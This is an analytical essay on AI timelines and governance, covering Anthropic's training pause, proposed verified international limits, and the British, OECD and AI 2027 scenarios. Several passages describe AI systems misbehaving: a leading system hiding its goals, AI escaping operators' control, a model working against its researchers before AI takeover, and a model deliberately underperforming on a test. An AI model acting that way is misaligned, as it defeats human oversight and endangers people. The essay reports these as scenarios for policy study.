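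Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, in a statement quoted in full in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The pause is only partial, because smaller experiments continue during the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

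Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. Its shares began trading ten days later, and they rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. The post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and a company can face legal action for making false statements in a prospectus.

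Even if everything happened as described, a six-week delay is short. Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. Six weeks would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it, unless Chinese companies slowed down too or American export controls held them back for as long.

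Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan fails here. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

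The two men disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If it takes a year or two, better export controls and a modest slowdown at home might provide the time. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough. Nobody can settle this yet, but an unsure government has a reason to prepare for negotiations now, since an agreement would take years to design and could be needed at short notice.

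### What a verified agreement would need

A company can start and end its own pause whenever it likes, but a government entering an agreement has to worry that the other side will cheat. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

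To illustrate her point, suppose a government scores a continued race at 0, a pause that both sides keep at +10, and a pause that only it keeps at −30. If it thinks the other side will comply with probability p, pausing is better than racing when 10p − 30(1 − p) is above 0, which means p must be above 75%. If inspectors can catch cheating early, so that a pause only it keeps scores −5 instead, pausing is better whenever p is above a third. Inspection helps even if neither government trusts the other more, because it limits the damage if the other side cheats.

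A working agreement would have to settle at least four things:

- what developers may not do, in terms that every company and country can measure in the same way
- how inspectors would find out about a secret training run
- what happens to a country or company that breaks the rules
- what researchers have to achieve before the limit rises or ends

American companies are already having trouble with measurement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI, according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* in The Straits Times. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). He expects important new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to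 0.7.

Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models' scores per token look better. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 units. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.77 per token and hasn't reached Pachocki's range, while one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.63 and has already passed through it. Dividing the error by the number of letters would solve this problem. But the companies would still need a test passage that none of their models had seen in training, and a developer could stay under the limit by deliberately making a model do badly on the test.

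OpenAI also hasn't explained what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei's proposals are more specific. He wants Congress to require adequate safeguards before companies train or deploy models above capability levels set by a government agency. Companies couldn't use a much more powerful new model to improve its successors for roughly the first 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend this period considerably. Such a law could bind every American company, including those that didn't volunteer, but it would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

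Chips may offer a way to check on both countries. In October more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed pausing the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train such models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for building new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* in Nautilus. They think it could work because a few companies control much of the chip supply chain.

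The concentration of chip production that makes the world vulnerable to a war over Taiwan would therefore make a pause easier to enforce. But a blockade would cut the supply of chips for both training and inference, while the researchers' plan would let hospitals and businesses keep expanding their use of existing AI. The plan would also have to deal with the training chips already in data centres, which could be used to train new models for years after the last factory stopped making them. The agreement would weaken if factories outside it learned to make good training chips.

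Talks between the two governments are far from this stage. In September they agreed to meet by November for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government put that understanding in a written statement, and it doesn't limit the training of models.

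Scenario writers had mostly imagined a pause as a finished treaty or a ban. The answer to CFG's question about binding international limits was no in 2023 and is still no at the end of 2026. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the leading companies have begun to slow themselves down and ask for rules, or that they might stop doing both if a competitor pulled ahead.

### Public backlash as a cause

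Voters could force a pause that neither AI companies nor the president wants. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30 the figure was 73%, up from 61% two years earlier.

The Pew figure is close to CFG's 70% threshold for a backlash, but that threshold refers to people who want AI progress to stop completely. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still want it to cure diseases, or think that nobody can stop it. The survey also covered only Americans. It shows that many people have a reason to turn against AI, but a poll that regularly asked whether governments should halt development would be a much better signpost.

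Recent changes in American politics would make a backlash against AI more effective. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI policy. But voters had many other reasons for their choices, so the result is weak evidence of anger about AI. Congress would also need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a pause over Trump's veto, which would require many Republican votes.

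A pause that came from public anger might also be badly designed. People worried about jobs could demand limits on the use of AI at work or on new data centres in their area. These would slow AI, but companies might respond by giving their remaining computers to the research that Amodei and Lifland most want to slow. The pause would also apply only in the United States, and the next Congress could end it. Lifland thinks a pause by the United States alone could still help if American negotiators used it to persuade China to join. They would have less than a year before Chinese companies caught up, by Amodei's estimate of the lead.

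## British and OECD scenarios that carry no probabilities

A chip shortage or an agreed pause would also affect countries that had no say in it, because most governments rely on AI that American and Chinese companies build. Officials have written two sets of scenarios to help such governments prepare for AI in 2030. One comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, and the other from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both sets describe several futures and deliberately give no estimate of how likely any of them is.

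### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and quickly drafted its first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The government released the resulting report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), to the public only in April 2025.

The team chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and whether countries cooperate. It gave each one two plausible extremes for 2030, for a total of 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then used morphological analysis, as CFG did, to remove combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

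The elimination step cut the set by a factor of about 2.5, almost the same as CFG's 2.4, but it left the British experts only 13 combinations to choose from, compared with CFG's 210. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the method and gives these totals but does not list the 19 combinations removed, so outsiders cannot redo this count as they can CFG's.

The 2023 team deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It wanted scenarios in which the British government had taken no action, and most of its experts thought government would have to act to secure the benefits of AI and limit the risks. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. In a small public consultation based on the scenarios, people found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, perhaps partly because the scenarios included no largely favourable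 future.

### The 2026 revision

The office published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, with help from the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the five uncertainties and added a sixth by separating job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. Each uncertainty has a five-point scale. The office also grouped the scenarios by how AI capability develops. Progress slows in the first two scenarios, continues in the next two and takes off in the last.

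| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI disrupts less than people expected |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Cheap open models spread, and attackers use them |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, but people still oversee most tasks |
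| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Equally capable AI replaces many office workers, and the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI beats experts at nearly all mental work, and the leading system hides its own goals |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the story itself and 2 in an annex. The office says it used the same method as before, but it reports no new shortlist or vote, and four of the five stories are revisions of old ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with some benefits.

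The two slow scenarios are a strength of the set because their AI systems have nearly the same abilities, but progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of present designs. In Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. A British official can compare these causes, which CFG's yes-or-no question about automated research couldn't separate. Open Frontier is a mild test of a shortage, though, because businesses carry on by switching to open models that need less computing power.

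### Futures that lie off the scale

The ends of the scales exclude some futures from every scenario. A 1 for capability still means AI that is much more capable than it was in mid-2026, and in both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028, so the set has no future in which AI stops improving. A 5 for cooperation means that countries agree on shared standards while they continue to compete and build military AI. A binding pause would be beyond the top of that scale. The office also assumes in every scenario that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the events it describes.

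The scenarios also omit a future in which AI is highly capable but little used. Adoption is 4 or 5 in all three scenarios where capability is 3 or more. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, because people trust reliable systems and find more uses for them. It acknowledges that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is restricted or if laws, habits and organisations hinder the use of AI, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

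The 2023 set did include such a case, a story called *Unpredictable Advanced AI* that scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption. This is an odd combination to drop, because the office's own evidence suggests that the world already looks a little like it. In 2026, AI systems beat experts in some fields, but only about one in four firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The office also cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice got higher ratings. If the law required a doctor to read every scan, hospitals could have excellent AI for years and still train as many radiologists as before.

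The revision also dropped a version of the many-tools future. The 2023 scenario about job losses depended on capable but narrow systems, each built for particular work, while its successor, Transformation Economy, depends on general systems that match an average person at most mental tasks.

The British government takes no action in either set of scenarios. Officials can therefore test a policy by adding it to a scenario and asking what changes, without another government response affecting the result. This inaction also makes the worst scenarios hard to believe as descriptions of 2030. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession and AI becomes the decisive political issue, yet ministers do nothing. The 2023 report called it implausible that the government would not act before 2030.

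The office doesn't fully follow its rule either. In the Augmented Growth scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries, of which Britain is one, have set shared safety standards. A department using this scenario to test whether Britain should push for international standards would be starting from a future in which that push had already succeeded.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, looked more closely at the technology and mostly left aside its ownership and its effects on jobs. They used evidence up to October 2025 and rated AI on nine abilities, from language and creativity to handling physical objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems in late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

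The four trajectories also give the length of software task that AI could complete more than half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would need. Each trajectory has two variants in which some abilities get ahead of the others or fall behind.

| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Narrow tools; simple agents |
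| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Simple robots; socially limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | Forgetful AI; digital-only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | AGI; superintelligence |

The variants differ in ways that a single capability score doesn't show. Forgetful AI, for example, is as creative as the AI in Progress Continues, but it can't permanently learn anything beyond its training. Its scores for social interaction and problem-solving are also a point lower, because both depend partly on memory. A company could give such a system a well-defined project but couldn't expect it to learn the job as a new employee would. It might still score 3 on the British scale, the same as a system that could learn the job.

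The narrow-tools variant is the closest either organisation comes to describing the many-tools future. But Hobbs and colleagues put it under Progress Stalls, as the result of developers trying and failing to build anything more general. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway, by contrast, is a future that people choose.

The British and OECD sets aren't independent. The three British trajectories closely follow the OECD's Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, and one description of what robots can do is word for word the same. Only the OECD's Progress Stalls has no British counterpart. The British office also thanks Hobbs as one of its outside experts. The sets' similarity is therefore weak evidence that either covers the full range of possibilities.

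### Why the OECD ruled nothing out

Hobbs and colleagues kept all four trajectories because they found serious arguments on both sides of each. Progress could stall if larger models brought smaller gains, or if training models to reason worked only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But researchers have steadily found better methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and a complete end to such improvements would be surprising.

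Progress could accelerate if AI did much of the work of improving AI. The evidence from software development was mixed in 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In a different trial, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Even very fast programmers would need chips and electricity for their experiments. Companies can probably keep expanding their training runs at the current rate until about 2030, when the largest could draw around 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States together used about 20 gigawatts.

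The researchers interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others doubted AI would match people within decades. The experts had little confidence in their own predictions.

However, "we can't rule it out" is a weak conclusion, because it is true of a future with a 40% chance and of one with a 1% chance. A minister who reads that a plateau and superintelligence are both plausible learns that neither is impossible. That helps if the minister had been ignoring one of them, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget.

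The scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the paper provided "empirical foresight" for that report's safety assessment. This suggests that the scenarios served as a range of capabilities to consider, not as a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Bengio, and thank five members of the safety report's writing team for their input.

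### How "Progress Stalls" has fared

Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2026. In its Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI systems can complete four-hour software tasks in 2030. METR's estimate for February 2026 was already 12 hours, and by May it had reached 16 hours.

All four trajectories turned out too slow for software over those first months. The OECD used a doubling time of seven months, so two hours in October 2025 would have become about three hours by February and four by May. Progress Accelerates would have been only slightly ahead, because its doublings speed up gradually.

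The later milestones are still some way off. Eight doublings from two hours take 56 months and give 512 hours, or about 21 days of 24 hours, so the OECD's 24 days for Progress Continues must be 24-hour days, not working days. On the same basis, the two days in Progress Slows are 48 hours, three times METR's figure for May.

AI's software abilities can no longer plateau at their 2025 level, but they could still plateau at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Progress Stalls also covers nine abilities, and software is one of the easiest fields in which to train AI, so progress in coding doesn't show whether robots have become better at handling unfamiliar objects. The scenario's first numbers were wrong, so it needs higher ones and a later starting date, but planners shouldn't drop it.

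The British scenarios have a similar problem with what counts as a continuation of current trends. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. An annex to the same document gives the doubling time as seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would therefore complete month-long software projects half the time by early 2027 at the faster rate, or by spring 2028 at the slower one. The scenarios in which progress "continues" have AI doing month-long tasks in 2029 or 2030. These scenarios also require AI to be reliable and to match people at most mental work, which could take much longer, but for software alone this middle trajectory looks more like a slowdown.

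### The case for leaving probabilities out

The British office puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and Hobbs and colleagues say that accurate ones would be difficult to assign. Leaving probabilities out also makes technical sense, because they can add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes will happen, and the British office expects the real future to mix elements of its stories or move from one to another. Taken literally, each story is one of 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of scores, so any exact combination is very unlikely.

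Numbers could also seem more certain than they are. If the office had given the Take-Off scenario a 12% chance, officials would probably have kept repeating the figure long after they forgot how little evidence supported it. The OECD's nine experts disagreed on whether human-level AI was a few years or many decades away.

A low probability might also give people an excuse to stop reading. A minister who hears that a scenario has a 5% chance may treat it as something that won't happen, even though removing a 5% risk of a £200 billion loss to the country would be worth up to £10 billion. Without a number, the minister has to consider the scenario's effects before deciding whether to ignore it.

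### The case for putting them in

The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that readers will make up their own. They could easily do this by counting the scenarios and giving each an equal chance. In 2023, two of the five British scenarios had the top score for capability and one had the bottom. In 2026, one had the top score and two had the bottom. A reader who counted them would conclude that the chance of the most capable AI had fallen from 40% to 20%, and that the chance of the slowest progress had risen from 20% to 40%. But the government's chief scientific adviser wrote that AI capabilities had "advanced dramatically" over the same period. The counts changed because the office merged two similar scenarios and lowered the capability score of another. The experts had picked the original five for variety, so counting them couldn't show how likely each outcome was.

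Planners also need some idea of likelihood to set priorities. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £8 billion if AI caused mass job losses, but nothing otherwise. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of those losses is above one in eight. One official sees mass job losses in two of the five scenarios, treats that as a 40% chance, and supports the programme. A colleague who privately puts the chance at 5% opposes it. They could argue about the programme without noticing that they disagree about the probability.

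The British office looks for actions that help in several scenarios. In its 2023 report, it suggested reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI well and working more closely with other countries. This is a good way to find cheap measures that are useful in almost every scenario. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to adopt an expensive measure that would help in only one scenario, such as a national reserve of chips.

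Judgements of likelihood get into the scenarios anyway. The office says in its key findings that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the finding implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios. The office adds that its findings are not predictions. But Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported that "the government expects" the market to stay highly concentrated, and described Open Frontier without mentioning the conflict. Readers of that article got an official opinion on the scenario's chances without a number that anybody could check later.

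Broad outcomes are better suited to probabilities than detailed stories, which overlap and contain too many particulars. The three British levels of capability barely overlap, and adding a fourth for stalled progress would cover nearly every case. The office could have asked its experts for a range of probabilities for each level, as some surveys do, and left the stories without any. A planner with a specific decision needs even less. For the retraining programme, it would be enough to know whether the chance of mass job losses was clearly above one in eight, clearly below it or too close to tell.

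### What one department did with them

There is little public evidence of how officials have used the scenarios. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 set and that demand for it is regular. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops for the new set. The only use the Office describes in detail is by the Department of Health and Social Care, which has now done a real version of the invented health ministry's exercise.

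The department kept the office's framework but restated the uncertainties in its own terms. Under access, it asked whether the health service could run AI on a large scale and whom it would then depend on, and under cooperation, whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it. The department then extended each story it had chosen further into the future, to see how the health and care system would cope with more extreme conditions. To compare the stories, it examined the effects of each on patients, staff, care services and inequality. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the stories were believable and complete, and revised them.

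But the department used only three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that highly capable AI would exist, reasoning that the important question for health care was how Britain would use it, not whether it would arrive. That assumption may well be right over the longer period the department was considering. But leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier amounts to giving them a probability close to zero, although the office had withheld probabilities partly so that people would look beyond the future they expected.

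The two missing scenarios also contain some of the hardest problems for a health service. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care. In Open Frontier, attackers frequently disrupt critical infrastructure, and AI systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages. A strategy that worked for a hospital in the other three scenarios could still fail if the AI the hospital bought worked less well than expected, or if patients refused it. The case study describes the department's method but doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result.

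## AI 2027 and the trouble with detailed stories

The British and OECD reports describe several futures briefly and give them roughly equal attention. *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, instead follows one future almost month by month, including a fictional company's electricity use and approval ratings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and four co-authors published it through the AI Futures Project in April 2025. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance.

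In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. In March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineer, and by December it has one that is far better than any human at every mental task. Researchers find signs that the newest model is working against them, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. If they keep racing, AI systems gradually take over the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control, though perhaps only a few people hold that control.

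### Writing the story twice

Kokotajlo had already written a year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In it he anticipated AI models reasoning in steps before answering, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to do more damage than it has so far. CFG contrasts this story with scenario sets that have many branches, because it traces only one path.

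Work on the sequel began in early 2024. The team first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

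AI 2027 also came with forecasts of computing power, AI's goals, when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that. Only some of these were foundations for the story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text. For the AI's goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The coding and improvement forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly served to explain what the team already thought. The fact that these two forecasts agree with the story is therefore only weak evidence for the forecasts or the story.

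The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. They added the other both to show what success might look like and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write an ending in which a much longer slowdown gave researchers enough time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the international politics believable. The two published endings share everything up to the committee's decision in late 2027. Neither covers a future in which AI stops improving before then, or in which a war cuts off the supply of chips.

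### The year in the title

AI 2027 presents its story as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy. But it uses 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

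AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from 2027. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian article based on the Guardian's, said the authors had moved their forecast for fully automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. That compares their old most likely year with their new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years in nine months, which is still a substantial change. The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, because they put 2027 in the title and made their medians much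 less prominent.

The forecasts have since moved back towards the story. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new forecast relies heavily on a very uncertain number. It also assumes that there will be no slowdown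 of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to discuss.

### How the authors graded it

One advantage of a detailed story is that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first months of the story with events and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The review judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though it acknowledged that some were easy because they were already true when *AI 2027* was published.

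By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The part of the story about early 2026, when AI starts to automate coding, held up well. The part about the middle of the year did not, because there was no sign of China's government merging the country's AI research into one national effort, as it does in the story.

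These grades depend on the authors' own choices. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, but averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The authors preferred the lower range because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the story began. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the grade of only 17% for that measure was due more to this change than to slow growth.

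A single speed is also a poor way to describe a future that differs from the story in more than pace. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A company with no lead has less room to pause, so a close race differs from a race with a clear leader in more than speed. The authors note such differences in words, but the percentage that people quote doesn't reflect them.

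### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger titotal in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the coding forecast extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and even infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one second or one day, so the assumed acceleration matters far more than the data.

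The AI 2027 team argues that some acceleration makes sense, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no maximum task length to measure. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had found real problems and that the team had changed its model. He rejected titotal's broader argument that such forecasts have little value. By August 2026 the team preferred a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues now say it is unclear what length of task, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding.

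The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, made the more useful objection that AI would need many more practical skills and that society has enormous inertia. His objection is a good reason to doubt the story's boom in robot factories from 2028, but a weaker reason to doubt that a company could automate its own research, which requires far less cooperation from the rest of society.

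Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely. For example, AI 2027 specifies the AI's exact goals, and he recalls giving that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He argues that any real future will also contain many details that would have seemed unlikely beforehand, and that a vague account gives people nothing to argue with. The story should therefore be judged on its general shape, though readers don't easily separate that from the details.

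### Why detail makes a story convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes an event seem more likely. They described Linda to 142 students as 31, single, outspoken and bright, and said she had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

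Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the whole sequence easier to believe.

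Later researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but 57% still made the error when the option said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Asking for counts instead of percentages helps more. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of people made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many men out of 100. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who had disagreed about this, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as neutral arbiter, and the three reported in 2001 that counting removed the error in some versions of the question but not in others. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that work in 2021 and concluded that neither counting nor clearer wording eliminates the error where it occurs.

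Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people who imagined the University of Pittsburgh's football team having a good season were more likely than those who imagined a bad season to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game. Carroll attributed both results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

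This finding has limits too. Ariel Levi and John Pryor ran a similar experiment before a 1984 presidential debate and found that imagining a winner made little difference unless people also thought about reasons for the win. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. When its symptoms were vague and hard to picture, imagining them made students think they were less likely to catch it. Simply stating that AI might take over the world may therefore persuade few people, while *AI 2027* gives readers a reason for every step and makes the result easy to picture.

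The probabilities of competing futures must add up to 100%, so raising the probability of one means lowering the probability of others. If a reader raises the chance of something like *AI 2027* from 10% to 40% because the story was vivid, the combined chance of all other futures falls from 90% to 60%, even though the reader has learned nothing against any of them. The transport experts in Phadnis's workshops similarly shifted towards investments that suited the one scenario they had worked through.

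Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is a useful way to check how likely the whole story is. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader can find every step believable, yet the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

*AI 2027* also faced the opposite problem. The story would have been too calm if it had always followed the most likely event for the next month. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. Nothing strange is the best guess for any given month, but the chance of three years without a strange event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. He thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, though critics would then have objected to each one.

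### How multiplying steps can go wrong

Multiplication can also make a future look much less likely than it is. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders considered AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical work, as cheaply as people. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier ones had been met:

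| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The world produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI don't delay it | 90% |
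| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

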